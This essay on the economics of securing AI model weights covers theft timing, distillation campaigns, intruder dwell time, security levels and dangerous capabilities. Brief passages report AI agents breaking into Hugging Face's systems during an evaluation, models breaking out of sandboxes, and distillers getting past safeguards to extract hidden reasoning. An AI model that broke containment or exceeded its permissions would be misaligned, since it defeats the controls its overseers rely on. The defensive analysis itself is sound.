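The expected loss from theft is highest in the closed model's third month on the market and in the exposed model's last month before release. Before release, the loss a theft would cause hardly changes, so the expected loss rises and falls with the chance of theft. After release, that chance has to grow by more than 19% a month for the expected loss to keep rising. For the closed model, it grows from 3% to 4% and then 5%, which is fast enough, but the expected loss starts to fall once the chance levels off. If the chance never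 changed, all the months before release would be equally dangerous, and each month after release would be safer than the one before.

Over the 15 months from three months before release to the end of the first year, expected losses total about $127 million for the closed model and $126 million for the exposed one, ignoring the possibility that a model is stolen twice. The six months from three months before release to three months after account for 68% of the exposed model's losses. They account for 47% of the closed model's, not much more than their 40% share of the period. A developer with tight security before release therefore has less reason to concentrate its security spending around the launch.

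Frequent releases make the weeks around any one release hard to single out. A developer that released a new model every 11 weeks, the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, would always have at least two models within three months of their release, before or after. It could move its strictest protection from one model to the next, but it would have no period between releases when it could relax its security.

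### Leaks and access before public release

Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of the model's ability to attack computer systems. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies' internal models, a misconfigured content management system exposed information about Mythos Preview in March 2026, earlier than Anthropic had intended. Later that month, the company accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant.

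Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April, according to The Next Web, along with Project Glasswing, a programme giving a limited number of companies access. A group of outsiders gained access the same day. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes them as a handful of people in a private online forum. One worked for an Anthropic contractor, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. The group guessed where the model was by using that person's access and information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training company. Two weeks later the group was still using the model, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

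Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the contractor's systems, and these reports contain no claim that the group copied the weights. Its members could use the model much as a customer would, so the commercial damage was probably small. However, they got in through a partner during a release that was supposed to be tightly limited, using information from an earlier leak at a different company. Bloomberg learned of the group only because someone told its reporters, and a spy who had copied the weights would have had strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

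*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that internal models need stronger protection than the models a company sells. Some internal models have no safeguards, because researchers need to find out what the model can do without them. Others have access to the company's training systems, and researchers deliberately train a few to behave badly to study the behaviour. The essay estimates that leading companies are at roughly RAND's security level 3 and recommends at least level 4 for any internal model that poses more risk than the company's best public one.

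A developer has a commercial reason to follow this advice for its next flagship, but not for every internal model. Nobody would buy a model that researchers have trained to misbehave, so the company would lose few sales if someone stole it, however dangerous the copy might be.

OpenAI had to strengthen its security while still developing a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the most serious level of cyber capability on its scale. Tests over the previous few days had changed its assessment. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights.

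OpenAI also paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and acknowledged on 1 September that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Fortune (2026) called the August pause OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns. In July, the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to that incident, although it had shown how urgent they were. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI extended the effort to monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

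Astra's abilities had therefore grown before the controls around it met OpenAI's own standard. This resembles the exposed timeline, in which a model has its full value while its protection is incomplete. OpenAI hasn't reported any theft of Astra's weights, and its main concerns were misuse and the model acting without permission.

Sales lost to theft would rarely be enough to justify a pause like this. If a model's value halves every four months and a pause postpones its release by two weeks, the owner loses about 8% of what the model would have earned. In the earlier market example, a thief's copy cost the owner a fifth of its sales, so the delay would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of theft by nearly 40 percentage points. OpenAI's pause may have cost less, because stopping some of the training doesn't necessarily delay the release by the same amount. The harm that a stolen or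 uncontrolled model could do to other people is a much stronger reason to stop work on it.

### Distillation after release

A public release usually puts copies of the weights on more servers, including those of cloud partners, and gives competitors clues about which methods work, as o1's release did. Customers can also immediately start collecting the model's answers for distillation.

A distillation campaign can move to a new model within a day. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax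 redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic has since reported much larger campaigns. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives figures for five developers. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran throughout the period.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
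| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek collected more exchanges on an average day in July than in the entire campaign that Anthropic described in February. Alibaba's campaign also seems to have sped up. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June, or 640,000 a day, according to a letter covered in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). If that count was complete, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million a day from then until the end of July. Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day. But Anthropic can count only the traffic it recognises, so better detection may explain part of the increase.

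These counts don't measure how much the competitors learned, because one exchange may be a short answer and another a long piece of programming work. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in programming and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't give the results.

Anthropic is also an interested party, because it competes with these companies and supports American export controls against China. It attributes the campaigns to them using evidence such as internet addresses and information attached to requests. Other accounts broadly agree. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect answers. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models and described distillation as the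 core of the companies' development strategy (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*).

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek had released both. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1.

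They also claim that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model partly on answers from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time. A senior White House official had made a similar accusation. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who doubts the accusation. The commentator says K3 was in internal testing by April or May, before Fable 5 had been available long enough to be used this way, but offered no proof. If the accusation is true, Moonshot used a competitor's new model very soon after that model's release.

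Distillers sometimes target older models. Alibaba collected reasoning from both Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the answers less useful. Its staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A developer that guards only its latest release may therefore push distillers to an older model it still sells.

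Anthropic hasn't observed distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is available to the general public. It could have missed some, but the lack of known attempts fits the idea that distillation on this scale depends on public access.

### Defending a model that customers can use

Protecting the weights does nothing against distillation, because the competitor doesn't need them. Even if encryption, limits on outgoing data and strict approval rules all worked perfectly, a rival could still train on millions of the model's answers. The period after release therefore needs a separate budget.

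A rough calculation shows how large that budget might be. Suppose a model gives its owner an advantage worth $1 billion a year on release day, and distillation shortens the advantage's half-life from six months to four. With a discount rate of 10%, the present value of the advantage falls from $673 million to $459 million. Under the formulas that Gordon and Loeb tested, a company should spend at most 37% of this $214 million loss to prevent it if it would otherwise be certain, or about $79 million. The two-month difference is an assumption, and nobody has measured how much of a competitor's progress comes from distillation.

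Some of this money would go to detecting abnormal use. A single request from a distiller may look harmless, such as Anthropic's example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The same prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. The three American agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest.

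Account checks make it harder for banned users to return. Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned it, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and can require users to prove their identity. But SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought records of Claude conversations from data sellers, and MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. Account checks can't stop a customer from selling the answers later.

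A developer can also make its models' answers less useful for training. Claude, for example, shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic's API returned a reference that let Claude look up its earlier reasoning in later requests. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into the full text in new sessions. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts from changing the conversation before the reasoning, a common way to extract it. The agencies go further and suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If a developer mistook a paying customer for a distiller, it would then be selling that customer worse answers without saying so.

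Most of these defences have to be ready on release day. At Alibaba's peak rate, a distiller could collect in less than five days as many exchanges as MiniMax did in its first campaign. The developer would gain little from detecting such a campaign a month later, although it could still stop the next one.

Slowing a campaign also has some value, because the competitor still has to train its own model on the answers. With a half-life of four months, each extra month of delay reduces the owner's loss by about 17%. The defences can therefore be worth their cost without stopping every distiller. Spending on them should continue after a newer flagship arrives, since distillers may go back to the old model for as long as the developer sells it.

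### Films, games and press releases

Other industries have longer experience with goods that lose their value quickly. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Pre-Release Movie Piracy*, Ma, Montgomery and colleagues (2014) studied films that leaked before they reached cinemas. They added a variable for whether a pirated copy had appeared before release to standard statistical models for predicting box-office revenue. The leak data came from VCDQ.com, a website that tracked pirated films. An earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Pre-Release Movie Piracy on Box-Office Revenue* (2011), used data on 475 films and listings of releases from 2006 to 2009.

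On average, a leak before release reduced a film's box-office revenue by 19% compared with what it would have earned if piracy had begun only afterwards. Ma and his co-authors explain this result in *The Expendables 3 Leak and the Financial Impact of Pre-Release Piracy* (Technology Policy Institute). The figure measures the extra damage from an early leak, separately from the damage that piracy does anyway. Copies that appear after release may even bring in some viewers by getting people to talk about the film.

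The 19% estimate is less certain than an experimental result because pirates don't choose films at random. If they go after films the public is especially eager to see, those films might have earned more without the leak than the statistical model predicted, and the true loss would be larger. If studios guard their most promising films better, the leaked ones may have had weaker prospects, and the true loss would be smaller.

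Video game publishers have a similar reason to protect a new product, and many use Denuvo, software that makes a game hard to copy until somebody breaks it. William Volckmann compared PC games whose protection lasted different lengths of time. He estimated that a break soon after release costs a game about 20% of its total revenue, while one after about 12 weeks costs almost nothing. A defence that lasts three months therefore gives a publisher most of the benefit of one that never fails.

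Unpublished company announcements lose their value to thieves even faster. In 2015, American authorities charged a group of hackers and traders with stealing press releases from newswires, the services that distribute them, and trading shares before the news came out. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, put the profits at more than $100 million. A stolen earnings report was useful for only a few hours or days, but the scheme lasted about five years because the thieves could keep stealing new ones. An AI developer that tightened security only for each launch might likewise miss an intruder who broke in between launches.

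Frontier models differ somewhat from all of these goods. Anyone can watch a leaked film, but a thief needs expensive hardware to serve a stolen model to many customers and may prefer to keep the theft secret. A developer could therefore lose fewer sales to a theft than a film studio loses to a leak.

A film is also a finished product, so people who steal one can watch it or sell copies, but it won't help them make the next one. A thief with a model's weights can train the model further or use it to produce training data for another, without the limits and account checks that a distiller has to get around. The stolen copy can still help the thief build a competing model after customers have stopped wanting the original, so the table's four-month half-life may be too short for a thief who builds models.

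## Which defences can follow a model's age and which must be permanent

The main objection to spending less on security as a model ages is that an intruder who stays hidden in the developer's systems can copy each new model as it appears. A stolen model loses most of its commercial value within months or a year, but hidden access stays useful for as long as the developer keeps making good models.

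### What a foothold costs

Suppose a developer releases models often enough to keep its advantage at v0 a year. An intruder with a foothold copies each model immediately, so the developer loses the whole advantage while the intruder stays. If the developer evicts intruders at a yearly rate of ε, the average stay is 1 ÷ ε years. After eviction, the intruder still has the latest model, which then loses value at rate δ, as after any single theft.

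The chance that the intruder is still inside after t years is e^(−εt), so the expected loss is

∫ v0 e^(−(r + ε)t) dt + ∫ ε e^(−(r + ε)t) × v0 ÷ (r + δ) dt = v0 ÷ (r + ε) + (ε ÷ (r + ε)) × v0 ÷ (r + δ).

The first part is the advantage lost while the intruder is inside, and the second is the loss from the copy the intruder takes away. If v0 is $1 billion, r is 10% and the half-life is four months, a single theft costs $0.46 billion. A foothold costs $0.69 billion if it lasts three months on average and $1.33 billion if it lasts a year.

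A foothold is worth v0 × δ ÷ ((r + δ)(r + ε)) more to an intruder than a single theft, and this difference grows with δ. If models never lost value, an intruder would gain nothing by staying after stealing the first copy. When models lose value quickly, an intruder has to keep stealing new ones, so detection and eviction become more important compared with preventing any one theft.

The formula assumes that the intruder can reach the weights and use each new model immediately. Someone who can read a developer's email also has a foothold, but may never reach the weights.

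### How long intruders stay undetected

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, spent more than 500,000 hours investigating break-ins during 2025. The median intruder went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). The median was 122 days both for spies and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Mandiant links the overall rise to intruders who hide in edge devices, such as the routers that connect a company's network to the outside world. These devices usually lack standard monitoring software.

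Some of the longest stays involved BRICKSTORM, a malicious program that gives intruders lasting access. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* puts the average stay at 393 days. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) reported that the victims included American technology companies, software providers, law firms and outsourcing companies. An AI developer may depend on suppliers of all these kinds.

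The foothold formula uses the average stay. If the eviction rate is constant, this is the median divided by ln 2, which gives 20 days for all intruders and 176 days for spies. The table compares weights that lose half their value every four months with research methods that lose half every two years. Both have a v0 of $1 billion.

| Average stay | Based on | Loss from weights | Multiple of one theft | Loss from methods | Multiple of one theft |
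|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single theft | – | $0.46 billion | 1.0 | $2.24 billion | 1.0 |
| 20 days | All intrusions | $0.51 billion | 1.1 | $2.28 billion | 1.0 |
| 176 days | Espionage | $0.90 billion | 2.0 | $2.60 billion | 1.2 |
| 393 days | BRICKSTORM | $1.39 billion | 3.0 | $2.99 billion | 1.3 |

A spy who stays for a typical period therefore costs the developer about twice as much as a thief who copies one model and leaves. If the developer releases a new model every 11 weeks, an intruder who stayed for 393 days would be present for about five releases.

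These figures probably understate how long intruders stay, because investigators can count only the intruders that somebody found. Detection also doesn't always end the intrusion. According to Kutscher, BRICKSTORM routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up. On the other hand, a developer that watches its model servers closely may find intruders sooner than most of Mandiant's clients, which come from more than 16 industries.

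Evicting attackers faster has diminishing returns. Cutting an attacker's average stay from a year to six months saves $413 million per foothold for the weights. Cutting it to three months saves another $222 million, and cutting it to six weeks saves another $115 million. If the chance of a foothold is 10% a year, the expected savings are about $41 million, $22 million and $11 million a year.

Keeping network logs for longer is one of the cheaper improvements. Many companies delete them after 90 days, so after a 393-day intrusion they can't tell how the intruder got in or what the intruder took. An AI developer in this position wouldn't know which of its last five models a competitor or foreign state now had.

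### Controls that can tighten and relax

A developer can safely relax a control if doing so exposes only the ageing model, but it should keep any control that stops an intruder from getting into its systems and waiting there for the next release.

| Control | Can it follow one model's age? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List of people who may open a model's weights | Yes | A longer list exposes only that model |
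| Approval by two people before anyone moves the weights | Yes | The developer can drop the rule for one file and keep it for others |
| Extra staff watching for theft of a model | Yes | They can move to the next model |
| Limit on outgoing data | Yes, if each model has its own limit | A shared limit also protects newer models |
| Logs, software updates and searches for intruders | No | An intruder who gets in during a lapse may stay for the next model |
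| Vetted staff and secure buildings | No | They take a long time to prepare and protect every model |
| Trusted hardware and suppliers | No | A hidden flaw could expose every model that runs on the equipment |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include several adjustable controls in their levels. Level 3 has "just-in-time" access, which gives staff special permissions only when they need them. A developer could apply this and level 4's two-person rule to a model's weights from the end of training until the model's value has fallen.

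The strict rules should apply to a particular model's files rather than to a whole data centre. Otherwise, a developer that relaxed security six months after one release could expose an unreleased model on the same machines. With a release every 11 weeks, total spending on adjustable controls might hardly fall, but the developer could limit the inconvenience to people working with the newest two or three models.

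Adjustable controls also need permanent equipment and software. A rule that two people must approve a transfer is weak if one administrator can switch it off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) suggests dividing a cryptographic key between people, so that no one person can authorise an operation. Once such a system exists, the developer can easily change which models it covers.

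### Defences that take years to build

The slowest defences to put in place are secure buildings, staff vetting and supply chain security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any developer that may need level 3 or higher within several years to start preparing all three early. For level 5, they expect construction, accreditation and any necessary coordination with government to take years.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for this problem. The preliminary draft of level 5 requirements for AI developers concentrates on measures that need years of planning. The task force behind it wants developers to have the option of reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, although the draft doesn't commit either company to adopting it.

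The buildings follow American government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Their walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding blocks signals from electronic equipment that could reveal information. Builders have to include as many of these features as possible in the original construction. The rules that apply depend partly on what the developer wants to protect, because guarding research methods and preventing sabotage may require more than guarding weights alone.

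Hardware takes as long as buildings because chip makers need years to develop new security features. The draft calls for AI chips that can protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer they sit in. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, that protection still depends partly on the computer's main processor. A developer has to ask for improvements while the chip maker is still designing the chip, because nobody can add them afterwards.

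Staff vetting depends on government as well as money. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, and only people cleared for the highest level may enter the most secure areas without an escort. But private companies can't check people as thoroughly as a government can. In a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) called American clearance procedures too slow for the AI industry and said that developers would struggle to persuade their best engineers to move to remote data centres.

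The value of a single model cannot justify defences that take this long to put in place. If construction started on a model's release day and took two years, a model with a four-month half-life would have 1.6% of its value left when the building opened. Switching on existing level 5 defences takes six months, after which the model would have 35% of its value left. A developer that releases a new model every 11 weeks would have to decide two or three releases ahead to have these defences ready for a release.

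A better calculation counts the whole series of models. Suppose that a secure building costs $200 million, takes two years to complete and then prevents an average of one theft every five years for eight years. Over the life of one model whose theft on release day would cost $459 million, the building would save only $42 million, even if it were ready on that day. If the developer always has a new model of the same value to protect, the building saves $92 million a year. With the two-year wait and a discount rate of 10%, these savings are worth about $414 million today, more than twice the cost of the building.

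This calculation leaves out running costs, which may be the larger expense. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, argues that level 5 would be very costly mainly because it would slow development, so a company that adopted it alone would fall behind its competitors. It adds that developers can't wait until they need level 5 to start working towards it, because getting there in much less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. It therefore recommends preparing now and switching on the full restrictions only when necessary. The blog bases its estimates on conversations with security specialists and admits not knowing the details.

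The value of such an option depends on how much time it saves. Suppose that keeping it open costs $100 million a year. Once level 5 is needed, it would prevent losses of $2 billion a year but cost $1 billion a year in slower research, a net gain of $1 billion a year. A developer with the option reaches level 5 in six months instead of two years, and the extra 18 months are worth $1.5 billion. The option is worthwhile if the chance of needing level 5 is more than about one in 15 each year.

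A shorter construction time would make the option less valuable. Dean forecasts that a developer could go from level 3 to level 5 security for its model weights in about 12 months, but he assumes that a government makes this a top priority and that AI systems have superhuman cybersecurity skills. Even then, AI would probably help more with finding software flaws than with construction. AI Lab Watch suggests that companies start with security work that AI is unlikely to speed up much, which is a good argument for starting with buildings.

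### Protection that only has to outlast the value

Delaying a theft can be almost as useful as preventing it if the weights lose most of their value in the meantime. Dean's definition of weight security includes a time limit, so a developer reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing frontier weights in under two months.

A two-month delay is too short for commercial purposes, because weights with a four-month half-life would still have 71% of their value after two months. A developer that wanted no more than 10% to remain would have to delay the theft by 3.3 half-lives, or just over 13 months.

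A limit on outgoing data can create a delay of this length because model weights are so large. A 2-terabyte file is 16 trillion bits, so sending it out at 3 megabits per second takes about two months. The table assumes that the transfer starts on release day and uses the connection's full capacity.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 TB | Value left, 3-month half-life | Value left, 4-month half-life | Value left, 8-month half-life |
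|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Mbit/s | 6 days | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| 3 Mbit/s | 2 months | 63% | 71% | 84% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 6 months | 25% | 35% | 59% |
| 0.5 Mbit/s | 1 year | 6% | 13% | 35% |

If a model's weights lose half their value every four months, a thief copying them at half a megabit per second would finish when they had one-eighth of their value left. By then the developer would have released about four newer models.

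A long transfer also gives the developer more time to find the thief. If spies stay for 176 days on average, 71% would stay long enough to finish a two-month transfer, and 13% would stay long enough to finish a year-long one. If we also account for the model's fall in value but ignore discounting, the slower limit reduces the expected loss from an attempt on release day from about $230 million to $7 million.

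Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit around each "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network where the most sensitive models run. The limit would still hold even if nobody noticed the theft. They leave the figure open in their draft because it should depend on the model's size and the likely attackers. A low limit would make it harder to train one model across several sites, since staff would have to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives.

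Some thieves could finish sooner than the table suggests. Storing each number in the model with 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink the file to a quarter of its size and cut a year-long transfer to three months, though the model would lose some accuracy. A thief could also start copying before release, while the model still has its full value. A one-year transfer that began three months before release would finish with 21% of the model's value left instead of 13%.

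The model's answers also have to fit within the limit. At roughly 4.4 bytes per token of text, half a megabit per second can carry about 14,000 tokens a second, enough for about 280 people to receive answers at 50 tokens a second each. That might be enough for a research team but not for a public service. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. The strictest limits therefore suit models that only a developer's own staff use. A public release forces the developer to raise the limit while the weights are still valuable, and the developer must then rely more on encryption, access rules and monitoring.

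### What to do with old weights

Once a developer retires a model, protecting its weights costs much less. The model no longer has to answer requests, so the developer can encrypt the weights, store them on a disconnected drive and have different people hold the key and the drive. Commitments to preserve old weights, such as Anthropic's, rule out deleting every copy, but they don't require a developer to keep dozens.

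Extra copies are probably the greater danger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes of attack, and Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. When a developer retires a model, it should therefore find and delete the copies on research machines and partners' servers, because a year later everyone may have forgotten they exist.

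An archive of retired models is worth little more to a commercial thief than its newest model, because few people would pay for the older ones. In the running example, the theft of a year-old model would cost its owner $57 million, so the theft of an archive whose newest model is a year old would cost about the same. A loss of that size might justify a locked, offline store but not a new secure building.

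Models that the developer still uses need a different arrangement because their weights have to stay on working servers. The draft SL5 standard lets lower-risk models run outside the weight enclaves but within the isolated network. Using an older model can also save capacity at the enclave's boundary, because the newest model can send out a short plan for an experiment and the older one can carry it out.

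A developer can also publish an old model, which ends the cost of protecting its weights from theft. xAI, for example, published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after releasing Grok 4. But publication gives every competitor a free copy, and the developer can't undo this if the model later proves more valuable than it thought.

Storing a model's weights more cheaply, or publishing them, could expose research methods that are still secret. Suppose the theft of a method on release day would cost $2.24 billion, and the method's value halves every two years. If the weights reveal a tenth of that value, which is a guess, then from about five months after release, what they reveal would be worth more than the model. After a year, it would be worth $158 million and the model $57 million. After two years, the figures would be $112 million and $7 million.

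A model's weights show the size and arrangement of its layers, but they may show little about how the developer chose its data or tuned the training run. A developer that still uses an old model's secret architecture in its current models should therefore protect the old weights as carefully as the architecture itself, however little the old model could earn.

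## When stolen weights stay dangerous or become more valuable

A developer that relaxes security as a model's sales decline may expose weights that can still cause serious damage. A model that can help with cyberattacks or weapons stays dangerous after customers have moved on to a better one. A model that speeds up AI research may become more valuable to a thief, because the thief can use it to build better models.

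### Models with dangerous abilities

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability. The 2025 version of the company's framework, which AI Lab Watch quotes, reserves this level for models that can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a broad goal. By late November 2026, OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to thezvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #196*. Customers may prefer the newer models, but a thief with the original Astra could still attack the same systems.

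In July 2026, Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 for chemical and biological risks, meaning it has abilities relevant to making known weapons, but not as CB-2, the level for new weapons. This classification doesn't automatically apply to Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September.

Safeguards prevent much of the harm people could do with public access to these models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable blocks high-risk cyber tasks and most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic has also stopped people from using its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (September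 2026).

Stolen weights would run without these filters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't consider distillation a serious commercial threat, but he fears that a distilled copy could acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). Theft poses the same risk, and it transfers the model's abilities in full.

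### How long a theft adds to the danger

A theft adds to the danger only while the thief can do something that other people can't do with a free model. The added harm is therefore roughly

H = h × m,

where h is the expected harm per month and m is the number of months of early access. Early access ends when an equally capable model becomes freely available or when better defences make the ability useless. If a stolen model creates a 0.1% chance each month of an attack that causes $100 billion in damage, h is $100 million. Seven months of early access then cost the public $700 million, compared with the $459 million that the owner loses in the earlier example.

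In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at cyberattacks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

On AISI's 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older, and V4-Pro matched one that was five months older. AISI also ran longer tests in simulated computer networks. It thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours for one of these, a 32-step attack on a company. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when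 it was released, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks.

The table shows how much of the loss remains if the theft happens later. It assumes that the thief can use the weights immediately and that h stays constant until a free equivalent appears. The 24-month delay is an invented figure for an ability that open models are slow to match.

| Time of theft after release | Commercial loss, 4-month half-life | Added harm, 4-month delay | Added harm, 7-month delay | Added harm, 24-month delay |
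|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 59% | 25% | 57% | 88% |
| 6 months | 35% | 0% | 14% | 75% |
| 12 months | 13% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

With AISI's figures, the added harm disappears before the commercial value does, so a developer that counted the public's losses would spend more on protection at first, but not for longer. Under the spending formula, including a harm of $100 million a month with a seven-month delay raises the best budget on release day from $11.4 million to $24 million a quarter, but extra protection still stops being worthwhile after 8.8 months. With a 24-month delay, it remains worthwhile for 23 months.

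The case for relaxing protection therefore depends heavily on how long free models take to match stolen ones, and AISI warns against applying its estimate of that delay to abilities other than cyberattacks. A developer can't assume, for example, that a free model will match a stolen one in biology within seven months.

### Can the danger be left to fade?

As long as open models keep following the frontier, a dangerous ability will soon be available to everyone, and a theft brings the danger forward by only a few months. This is one argument for tolerating some risk of theft, but it is reassuring only if defenders use the time they have to prepare.

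In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI says its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. A later test suggests that open models were still some way behind. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

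Government action could also lengthen the delay. If American agencies stop Chinese developers from distilling American models, the best open models may fall further behind. Fewer people would then have dangerous abilities, but a thief would get more months of early access to them. Better defences against distillation are therefore a reason to spend more on protecting the weights.

Defenders can reduce the monthly harm before a free equivalent appears. If h falls at a monthly rate of d, the total becomes

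H = h × (1 − e^(−dm)) ÷ d.

If software companies fix flaws fast enough to halve the monthly harm every three months, seven months of early access do as much damage as 3.5 months at the original rate. Even if no free equivalent ever appeared, the total would equal only 4.3 months at that rate.

Some companies are using the time well by finding flaws in their own software. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that each round of work with a new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. But he also said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1, which means the earlier rounds had missed many flaws. Users are protected only once they install the fixes, and some organisations take far longer to do that than Firefox's users do.

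A theft shortens the period in which defenders have an advantage. AISI calls the months before open models catch up a preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses first. A thief who copies one of those models on its release day can start looking for the same weaknesses immediately. Some of the damage may also outlast the thief's early access, since an intruder who used a stolen model to enter a hospital's network can stay there after everyone else has an equally capable model.

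The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic said that defending against dangerous biological agents would take several years even in the best case. If a free model with the same abilities appeared after one year and defences took three, the theft would stop adding to the danger after the first year, but only because anyone could then cause the same harm. Preventing the theft would still have meant that fewer people had that ability during the first year.

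### Weights that help a thief build better models

The earlier formula for the loss from a theft assumed that the thief's advantage only declines. A thief who uses stolen weights for AI research may instead gain a growing advantage, because each improvement helps with the next. If that advantage would grow at a yearly rate of g without depreciation, the loss on release day becomes

L = ∫ v0 e^(gs) e^(−δs) e^(−rs) ds = v0 ÷ (r + δ − g).

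For the weights in the running example, a g of 1.5 raises the loss from $0.46 billion to $1.47 billion, because the advantage takes 14 months to halve instead of four. Once g reaches r + δ, which is 2.18 here, the formula no longer gives a finite value. The actual loss would still be finite, and its size would depend on how long the growth lasts.

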